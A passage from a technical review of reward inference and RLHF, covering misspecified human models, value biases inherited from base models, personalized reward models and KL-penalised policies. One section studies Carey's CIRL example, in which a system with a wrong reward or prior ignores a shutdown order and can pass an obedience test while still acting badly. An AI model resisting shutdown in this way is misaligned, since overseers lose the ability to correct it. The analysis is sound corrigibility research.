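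*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the behaviour model has to be. Its negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, and whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and under every reward. The inferred reward will still be badly wrong, with a squared error in its parameters of more than half the maximum possible.

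The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. A sufficiently narrow spike at a single action adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, but it has its full effect on the inference, which uses only the probabilities of recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since the biases would have to match the dataset.

Their positive result limits the error under stronger conditions. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, then

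average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour).

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters under the true reward. The theorem assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the model were right. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, c. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

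With c = 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the mean squared error to 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving that typical error requires a behaviour model with a quarter of the divergence. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't lower the limit.

For impatience, they also derive an upper limit on the divergence itself. In the example with discounts of 10% and 1%, four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 720, far too large to guarantee anything useful. The experiments are more encouraging. Across grid tasks and a lunar-landing game, smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a model to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward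 improved steadily. In both settings, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a reward with many weights offers more ways to mistake a behavioural bias for part of the reward.

### Separating goals from biases

Favouring simple explanations doesn't make it possible to also learn people's biases from the data. To show why, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

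The simplest planner and reward that reproduce a person's behaviour can be converted into other explanations of it with a few short instructions. One instruction applies the planner to the reward to produce the behaviour, and another builds a planner that follows that behaviour by rote, with a reward of zero everywhere. The program for this rote explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so a program that describes the person as seeking what she wants is nearly the same length as one that describes her as perfectly avoiding it.

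The Bradley–Terry model has this ambiguity because the probability σ(λ × (r(A) − r(B))) stays the same if both λ and the reward change sign. Designers resolve it by requiring λ to be positive, which assumes that people usually choose the option they prefer. No comparison can test that assumption, but few people would want to drop it.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that the explanation humans would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. It has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because a description of human motives can be long and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, much as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate what physicists observe. But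 the sign reversal would remain a problem even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, since its opposite would be about as simple.

They still hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let a system infer the rest from enough data, and they point to a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic errors. The evidence so far is mixed. Hong and colleagues cite 2019 work by Shah and others, which concluded that learning general biases without prior knowledge is difficult, and a 2021 study by Chan and others, in which knowing the type of irrationality made inference more accurate than it would have been with a perfectly rational expert. The useful assumptions may therefore be fairly specific, such as "this person is impatient".

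### A shutdown instruction that changes nothing

Wrong structural assumptions matter most when the feedback is an order to stop. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models assistance as a game in which a person and an AI system both aim to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and others showed in 2017 that such a system can have a reason to accept being switched off, because the instruction is evidence that its plan is bad. Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this reason disappears if the system's model is wrong.

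In Carey's example, an unknown parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action earns 2 if θ = 0 and loses 50 if θ = 1, while a safe one earns 1. In one system out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the system calculates that the risky action earns 2 or 54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because that action looks better under both values of θ. One time in twenty, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

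A shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help. The faulty system understands the order and may correctly infer that θ = 1, but it still calculates that continuing will earn 54.

In Carey's worked example, the error is in the reward function, but he says that a wrong prior causes the same problem. Suppose the reward function is correct, but the prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. Continuing then appears to earn 2, and the system can only interpret a shutdown order as a mistake. Now suppose the prior gives θ = 1 a small positive probability, and the person gives the wrong order one time in 200. A shutdown order then multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199. Stopping is better once the probability of θ = 1 exceeds 2/52, or about 4%, so the order works if the prior probability is above roughly 1 in 5,000.

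A broader prior therefore fixes the second case but not the first, since the flipped sign makes continuing attractive under every value of θ. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws the lesson from Carey that a system may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified. Defenders of the CIRL result can fairly reply that its theorem already requires a correct posterior. Carey answers that a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake.

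Milli and others proposed a check for such mistakes. The system obeys for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts the person's instructions. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the person from then on. Carey describes a system that passes this test and still fails. Its world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It therefore predicts the person's choices perfectly, but performs the bad action whenever the person would choose the good one.

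Carey also considers building in obedience. In his example, a system that must obey a shutdown order earns 0.9 on average, but the faulty version avoids the situation in which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy version shut down too. Compensating the system for exactly what it expects to lose by stopping works only if avoiding the button reduces its reward. He concludes that designers should aim for a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the prior and the reward are wrong, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to disable it. He leaves open how to build such a system.

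A system with correct assumptions can still remain uncertain about a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person who acts optimally but doesn't try to teach the system anything. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal, observing one of them can't make the system certain of the true goal. For example, if only one action is best for the true goal, and that action and one other are tied for best under the rival goal, seeing the shared action only doubles the odds of the true goal, even if the person never makes mistakes. More informative behaviour by the person would help here because the true goal is among the candidates, but it would not help if the prior excluded that goal.

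### Lower confidence when no reward fits

A system can watch for signs that none of its allowed rewards explains the feedback. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this by inferring the rationality parameter together with the reward:

p(w, λ | D) ∝ p(D | w, λ) × p(w, λ).

Most methods fix λ in advance. If the robot instead infers λ from the feedback, and some reward explains that feedback well, high values of λ become probable and the robot learns as usual. If no reward explains it, low values become probable. At λ = 0, the model predicts random behaviour under every reward, so the feedback doesn't change the belief about w. Only the product of λ and w affects the predictions, so the method fixes the length of w to make values of λ comparable.

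One example is a robot with features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It inferred the right weights both from a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table and from a real person's less tidy one, but the simulated demonstration led to the highest λ and the real one to a lower λ. When a simulated demonstration also kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights and was highest at the lowest values of λ.

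The 2018 version handles pushes in real time. It compares the effort of the actual push with the least effort that would have changed the robot's known features in the same way:

estimated λ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the push, u* is the most efficient alternative, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. For an arm with seven joints, squared efforts of 10 and 9.5 give a λ of 7, so the person was probably correcting something the robot knows about. Efforts of 10 and 2 give 0.44, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the push was relevant, and learns less when that probability is low.

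Twelve participants compared this method with one that learned fully from every push. When the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, its behaviour ended up significantly closer to what was desired with this method. When it had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

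That last result fits the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one. A robot that ignores a person's push away from her body no longer lowers the cup, but it still passes too close to her. If it discards whatever it can't explain, it is still overriding her, though more cautiously. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might discard such input in some settings and stop to ask in others. When the input is an order to shut down, whether the robot discards it or stops to ask matters more than the estimate of λ.

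The method also misses errors that look like ordinary noise. In the cup example, the woman's choices fit a weight of 1 on lowness and a λ of 1.05, which describes a plausible, somewhat inconsistent person who likes low cups. The robot can't distinguish her from such a person by height alone, however many similar pairs it shows her. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to be worse when the robot allows more kinds of reward, because a flexible model can fit almost any feedback. They call for more varied feedback, which none of the allowed rewards could fully explain if they were all wrong.

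### Wider reward classes

If a designer allows a wider range of rewards, fewer of them start at probability zero. A robot could also learn the reward's features from data instead of relying on a designer to choose them. But one correction fits many possible new features, and a robot that redesigns its reward after every correction risks overfitting to the latest one. Wilson's advice to use a flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity applies here, though such a model needs enough varied feedback to choose between the additional explanations it allows.

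A class that starts out wide may also narrow. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that modify themselves to score better on a narrow measure. Such an agent might discard distinctions that seem redundant for its reward but are necessary to represent consent or deception. The agent would then treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't report the effect in deployed systems.

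Even an unlimited class of rewards isn't enough if the person and the robot disagree about how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person is mistaken about which is which. Any reward that produces the right result under her beliefs makes the robot press the wrong switch, and any reward that makes it press the right switch looks wrong to her. They propose instead inferring which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, and planning for those using the robot's own knowledge of the switches.

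In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the formula for human mistakes with a limit, set by the designer, on how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour could be. Their method keeps every reward that is consistent with all these limits. They construct cases in which two standard approaches, one based on noisy rationality and one on ranking demonstrators, keep a fixed error while the new method's error bound shrinks towards zero. Their experiments on grid tasks and language-model fine-tuning also favour the new method.

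The limits are now the structural assumption. If the designer assumes that a demonstrator falls at most 5% short of the best possible result, but the real shortfall is 10%, the method excludes the true reward. More demonstrations cannot restore it, because each one can only remove rewards from the remaining set.

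## What reward models inherit from base models and average users

A large neural network can represent almost any reward, so it rules out far fewer rewards in advance than a weighted sum of three features does. But people's comparisons cover only a small part of what a reward model has to judge. Two important sources for the rest of its scores are the language model that developers build it from and, in systems that serve many people, the preferences of the average user.

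### How the starting point acts as a prior

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). To make a reward model, developers usually keep everything up to the hidden state and replace the last layer with a reward head, which outputs a single score. Training starts with random values in the reward head and the language model's learned values everywhere else, according to *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

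The first scores are therefore meaningless, and the inheritance works through the hidden states. In the simplest case, the score of an answer y is w·h(y), where h(y) is the hidden state, w is the list of weights in the reward head, and training changes only w. When a person chooses answer A over answer B, one training step under the Bradley–Terry model changes w by

step size × (1 − p) × (h(A) − h(B)),

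where p is the probability the model gave to that choice. The score of a third answer, C, then changes by

step size × (1 − p) × (h(A) − h(B))·h(C).

Suppose A praises independence, B praises loyalty, and C praises success. Nobody has compared C with anything. One base model represents success much as it represents independence, so the product (h(A) − h(B))·h(C) is 0.8. Another represents success more like loyalty, and the product is −0.3. With a step size of 0.1 and p = 0.5, the same preference for A over B raises C's score by 0.04 in the first reward model and lowers it by 0.015 in the second. If the product were zero, C's score would not change. The base model's associations thus act as the prior p(r).

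In practice, training also changes the hidden states, so this prior is soft. Yang and colleagues measured how much that matters using a small model from Google's open Gemma family and 400,000 comparisons. When they trained only the reward head, the reward model predicted 63.8% of held-out choices. Training the whole network raised this to 72.1%, so the base model's associations were a poor guide to what people chose.

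Changing them freely has a cost, however. The random reward head can distort what the base model has learned, and the reward model then does worse on unfamiliar material. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the original last layer next to the reward head and add a regulariser, a second training goal that preserves the network's ability to generate text:

loss = (1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text loss.

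On an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the most stable version raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% with 400,000 training comparisons, and from 70.3% to 78.7% with 40,000. The gain was larger with less feedback, as it should be with a good prior. But the tests only measured how often the reward model agreed with the test labels, and two equally accurate reward models can reward different things.

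### Love and freedom

Before *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, several of the same researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. One built on Llama, Meta's family of open models, scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten public reward models, the base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

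Christian and colleagues then tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used the same ten models from the public leaderboard RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. To measure values, they used a dictionary that psychologists had validated, which lists words for agency, or individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and for communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship). They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. They scored only the dictionary words on these prompts, because scoring whole vocabularies would have taken too much computation.

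When the prompts asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the values follow a bell curve, a random value from the higher group exceeds a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time.

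The reversal matters because a reward model might give some words high scores whatever the question. That tendency may explain some of the results from a second dictionary, of moral terms. On the question about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept their direction, so they are weaker evidence about values.

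The two families are also similar in that communion words outnumber agency words among their highest-scoring tokens. Of the tokens in both vocabularies, the ten highest-scoring for the Gemma-based models included on average 5 communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Most of the ten models differ in developer, size and training comparisons as well as base model, so this survey can't establish the cause. Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each as an answer. The split between agency and communion appeared again, including the reversal for negative prompts. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to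 continue text, so the difference existed before anyone collected comparisons for a reward model.

They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. When developers train a policy with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy has a known formula, and one can run that formula backwards. For any two models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

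r(x, y) = β × ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c(x) is the same for every answer. Used directly, this gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore dropped the constants and weighted each token by its average probability in the two models, p and q:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log ratio of 9.2 but a score of almost zero. One that rises from 10% to 50% has a log ratio of 1.6 and a score of 0.48. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

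In the comparison from Gemma to Llama on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The result is striking for a single question, but it can't show how the models would compare on longer answers about ordinary tasks.

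### How far comparisons close the gap

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one on Gemma 2 2B and one on Llama 3.2 3B. Both models in a pair used the same comparisons and settings, so any difference between them has to come from the base model. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and the others learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons in a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary.

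In the Skywork pair, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model "families" higher and "decision" lower. The comparisons were therefore making the two models more alike. The ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. At 16 comparisons per step, that was after roughly 50,000 comparisons, before the models had gone through the dataset once.

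This differs from the rating example, in which every further rating reduces the influence of the prior. One likely reason is the factor (1 − p) in the training step. A comparison the model already predicts with 95% confidence moves the weights only a tenth as far as one it predicts with 50%. Once a reward model predicts most of its comparisons well, further training on them changes it little, even if its scores for other answers still come largely from its base model.

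The gap at the end of training was smaller in models trained on more comparisons, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more. They warn against treating this as a general threshold, because they measured only two dimensions of value and two base models. Correcting many inherited values at once might take more.

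Results from a third base model support the warning. In an exploratory test, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. During training on the Skywork comparisons, the gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow and may have widened. It remained with the largest dataset, of 106,000 comparisons.

The models in the study with the most training data were trained by Yang and colleagues, who used their regulariser and more than 630,000 comparisons. The Gemma-based and Llama-based versions still differed strikingly in how they ranked agency and communion. The regulariser is designed to preserve what the hidden states contained before training, so this result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons without it would fail to close the gap. Christian and colleagues say that separating its effect from that of the base model would take more targeted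 experiments. If the regulariser is responsible, then as well as making a reward model more accurate on unfamiliar prompts, it helps the model keep the values of its base model. A developer who measures only accuracy would miss the second effect.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and the researchers' own training runs used only small models. However, the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, and the differences in the public reward models appeared at sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

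The training runs also don't establish how much of the gap between the Gemma and Llama models is override. People who compare chatbot answers seldom reveal whether they value freedom above love, and where they don't, Gemma's prior is not obviously worse than Llama's. But the gap narrowed, which shows that the comparisons have some bearing on these values, and two models that learned from them correctly should have kept converging. The best candidate for override is the part of the gap that more comparisons would have removed.

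In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in trained policies. They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. They then estimated how each policy balanced honesty against kindness in situations such as commenting on a friend's bad cake. The base model appeared to affect this balance more than the dataset or the method did, and the largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

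### A variable for each user

Standard reward models also assume that all users share one reward, so they treat disagreement between users as noise. Suppose 70% of users prefer formal answers, 30% prefer casual ones, and everyone always chooses the style they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model then gives formal answers a reward that is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher, and a policy that maximises this reward writes formally for everyone. If users were evenly split, both styles would get the same reward, even though every user has a clear preference.

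*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption by giving each user a variable z, a list of numbers that represents the user's tastes. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), so the same answer can score differently for different people. Because z can't be observed directly, a second network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's comparisons as input and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z, with a mean and a variance for each number.

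The prior for z is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Training maximises

average of ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer | z) − γ × KL(q(z) ‖ standard normal),

where q(z) is the encoder's output and γ is the weight of the penalty. (The papers write β for this weight, but β already stands for the penalty on a policy.) The first term rewards predicting the user's choices, and the second penalises the encoder for placing a user away from the prior. For a single number with mean μ and variance σ², the KL divergence is

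½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty for diverging from the prior is 0 if the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for a user, and 0.82 if it outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Suppose the second output raises the predicted probability of each of the user's choices from 57% to 62%, which adds 0.084 to the log-likelihood per comparison. If the penalty counts in full against the sum over comparisons, as it would under Bayes' rule, the gain exceeds the penalty only with ten or more comparisons.

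The method worked well in Poddar and colleagues' tests. In one, artificial users judged answers by either helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the users disagreed. A shared reward built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of the choices, about chance, while the method with a user variable predicted 74.8%. A plot of the variable showed the two types of user in separate clusters. When the researchers randomly flipped half of a test user's answers, which removed all information about that user, accuracy fell to the level of the shared reward. It should, since the average is a sensible guess when nothing is known about a user.

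### When the user variable collapses

A user can also get the average reward even when their feedback is perfectly informative. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning is prone to posterior collapse, a known failure in other latent-variable models. When this happens, the encoder outputs the prior for every user, the reward model ignores the user's latent variable z, and all users get the same reward.

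Kim and Kim trained reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 family on artificial users of two types (helpfulness and honesty) or four (adding instruction-following and truthfulness). They counted a number in z as active if its mean varied enough between users. If no numbers are active, the encoder treats all users alike. The table shows the average share of active numbers in the original method for three penalty weights.

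| Penalty weight γ | Two types, 3 billion | Two types, 8 billion | Four types, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% | 0% |

With four types of user, the variable collapsed in every setting. With two types, it collapsed completely at the smallest weight, the opposite of what one would expect if a heavy penalty caused the collapse. The penalty was very light. In these models z has 1,024 numbers. If each added the 0.82 from the example above, the total penalty at the middle weight would be about 0.0025, roughly a thirtieth of the 0.084 gained on each comparison.

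Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. Noisy comparisons of long, varied texts are hard to compress into a few numbers, so z is an unstable signal early in training, and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model can also predict many choices from the prompt and the answers alone. Once it ignores z, the comparisons no longer train the encoder to distinguish between users. Only the penalty still affects the encoder, and even a tiny penalty then makes its output match the prior.

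Collapse is therefore worse than ordinary shrinkage, which weakens as ratings arrive. A collapsed encoder gives the same output after two comparisons or two hundred, so the user can't get a personal reward by supplying more comparisons. The standard normal prior is soft and doesn't rule out any user, but its effect on that user resembles that of a structural assumption.

Active numbers don't necessarily make the variable useful either. With two types of user and the middle weight, 88% of the numbers were active in the smaller model, so the encoder was distinguishing between users. But the model predicted 62.4% of choices, barely more than the 62.3% for a shared reward.

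These results seem to conflict with the clear clusters that Poddar and colleagues found on the same kind of data, though differences between the datasets may explain part of the conflict. If two equally common types of user disagreed on every pair, no shared reward could predict more than 50% of their choices. Kim and Kim's shared reward reached 62%, so their users must have agreed on about a quarter of the pairs or more. A reward model can learn from those pairs without z, so it gains less from using z and can more easily ignore it. Real users also agree on many things, so Kim and Kim's data are probably closer to real use in this respect.

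### Training on opposite users

Kim and Kim traced what a working encoder does by feeding it two versions of each user's comparisons. One was the original, and the other swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair to represent a user with opposite preferences. All users in the data ranked birds highest and rabbits lowest, but half preferred dogs to cats and half preferred cats to dogs.

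With the 3-billion model, the encoder learned to distinguish a user from one with every preference reversed. The reversed user's μ was close to −μ for the original, and the variances stayed the same. With the 8-billion model, the two outputs became identical during training, so reversing everything a person had said did not change the system's estimate of that person. A second test showed the same problem. Replacing a user's z with random noise from the prior barely changed a collapsed model's predictions.

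The remedy builds the healthy pattern into training. Its first part is an extra loss,

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where μ and ℓ are the encoder's means and log-variances for the user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the opposite. The cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first term is therefore 0 when the means are exact opposites and 1 when they are identical. If all the means are zero, as in a collapsed encoder, it is ½, so collapse is no longer free. The second term, to which Kim and Kim gave a small weight of η = 0.1, keeps the variances similar.

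The second part lets the distribution over z take more complex shapes than a Gaussian, because users' tastes may form several clusters. It splits the encoder's additional output into a component that reverses when the choices are swapped, which shifts the distribution, and a component that stays the same, which stretches it. The third part adjusts how strongly z affects the reward, so that a clear signal about a user counts for more than an uncertain one.

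With this method, the variable did not collapse in any setting. With four types of user, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.6% for the smaller model and from 57.1% to 62.2% for the larger one. With two types, it rose by only about one point. Training the smaller model took about 2% more computing time. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the smaller model still reached 61.4% accuracy.

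The extra loss was not enough by itself. In the larger model on four types of user, the more flexible distribution alone gave 59.1% accuracy and 11% active numbers, and adding the loss raised these to 62.1% and 94%. But combining the flexible distribution with the third part, without the loss, worked almost as well. The loss mattered more in the smaller model, where accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.5% without it. The loss assumes that someone with opposite choices is the mirror image of the original user. This suits a pair such as concise and detailed answers, but two people who reject the same answer may do so for unrelated reasons.

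The remedy also depends on how many comparisons each user supplies. The main experiments used up to eight per user. With only two to four, much of the advantage disappeared, and the smaller model reached 58.1% on four types of user, against 56.9% for both the original method and the shared reward. The original method did no better than the shared reward even though 31% of its numbers were active in this test.

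### When to borrow from other users

With so few comparisons, a system has to get most of its information about a user from elsewhere, and other users are a better source than a designer's guess. The writing assistant from the rating example shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose a user dislikes formality, with a true value of −1. The user gives four ratings that average −0.8, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. Data from other users show that 70% have values near +1 and 30% near −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group.

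| Prior for the new user | Estimate after four ratings |
|---|---|
| Designer's guess: mean +1, standard deviation 0.2 | +0.75 |
| One Gaussian fitted to all users: mean +0.4, standard deviation 0.94 | −0.53 |
| Two groups, in proportions 70 to 30 | −0.96 |

The designer's guess overrides the ratings and produces an estimate with the wrong sign. The single Gaussian gets the sign right but pulls the estimate towards an average that describes almost nobody. With the two-group prior, four ratings raise the probability that the user belongs to the minority group to about 99%, which moves the estimate close to that group's typical values. Pooling therefore works much better when it preserves the differences between users than when it reduces them to a mean.

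Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, apply this idea where pooling is hardest. In federated learning, each participant's data stay on that participant's own device, and a server combines only what the devices have learned. Every device trains on few comparisons, and Koo and colleagues argue that the KL penalty then dominates and the user variable collapses. They replace the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of the distributions that other participants have learned:

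prior for user i = Σ wⱼ × qⱼ(z).

Each device learns its own weights wⱼ, so it can draw mainly on participants with similar tastes. Another loss term separates the groups of users.

In their experiments, half the participants had only helpfulness comparisons and half had only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often the resulting model's answers beat those of a fixed baseline. In a test with 20 participants, the researchers trained on ten and evaluated on the other ten. For these new participants, the version with a standard normal prior won 49% of the time on helpfulness and 75% on harmlessness. The full method won 63% and 91%, nearly as much as for the participants it had trained on. It also served minorities better than a shared reward did. When only a fifth of participants cared about helpfulness, it won 65% of the time on that measure, compared with 44% for the shared reward.

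A strong prior from the base model can also stop a system from learning about its users, even if the prior over users is reasonable. In these experiments, when a base model already strongly favoured one answer, as Qwen-2 0.5B did, the user variable z received little training signal and collapse got worse. To counter this, Koo and colleagues hid the base model's preference in half of the training steps, so that the system had to use z to predict the choice.

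Most of this evidence comes from artificial users with one clear priority each. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used data from real people, including 5,652 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers trained a user variable with a form of Kim and Kim's swap loss and used it to predict held-out answers. On that survey, predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with a respondent's own profile than with someone else's. On a second survey, of opinions and beliefs about the world, information about the respondent improved predictions much less, whichever method the researchers used.

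For the second survey, Xu and colleagues deliberately moved each profile towards the average when steering a language model's answers:

adjusted profile = average + s × (profile − average).

At s = 1 the system uses the individual profile unchanged, and at s = 0 it treats everyone as the average user. The researchers chose s using a separate group of respondents. This lets a designer measure the strength of the prior, whereas in a collapsed model s is effectively 0 without anyone having chosen that value.

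Even a well-measured prior is wrong about some users. In the writing example, a user who is indifferent to formality might give four ratings that average 0. These ratings fit both groups equally well, so under the two-group prior there is still a 70% probability that the user likes formal answers and almost none that the user is indifferent. Correcting this would take many more ratings, because the data that produced the prior included nobody like this user.

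## The penalty for leaving the reference model

A policy trained on a reward model's scores may not follow people's preferences, even if the reward model has learned them perfectly, because the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy can keep an answer rare when most people prefer it. The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, so we can calculate when the reference policy outweighs the reward.

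### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Since r(y) equals β × ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the two sums combine into one:

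J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))).

The terms π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β × ln Z.

The policy affects only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that the result was already known from research that treats control as inference.

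Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. When β is large, the evidence is weak and the update is "modest", as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it. This posterior is a distribution over answers, whereas the posterior in Bayesian reward inference is a distribution over rewards. The formula takes the reward model's scores as given, so π* doesn't represent any uncertainty about what people want.

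Korbak and colleagues point out that their interpretation distinguishes between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach it in training. If the reference policy overrides people's preferences, the fault is in the target, and better optimisation won't remove it.

### When the preferred answer overtakes

Dividing the formula for answer B by the formula for answer A cancels Z. In logarithms,

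ln(π*(B) / π*(A)) = ln(π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)) + (r(B) − r(A)) / β.

B is therefore more likely than A only if

r(B) − r(A) > β × ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)).

Suppose the reference policy gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, but 75% of people prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's reward is higher than A's by ln 3, or 1.10. Under the reference policy, the log-odds of A over B are ln 99, or 4.60.

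| β | Log-odds for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 8% |
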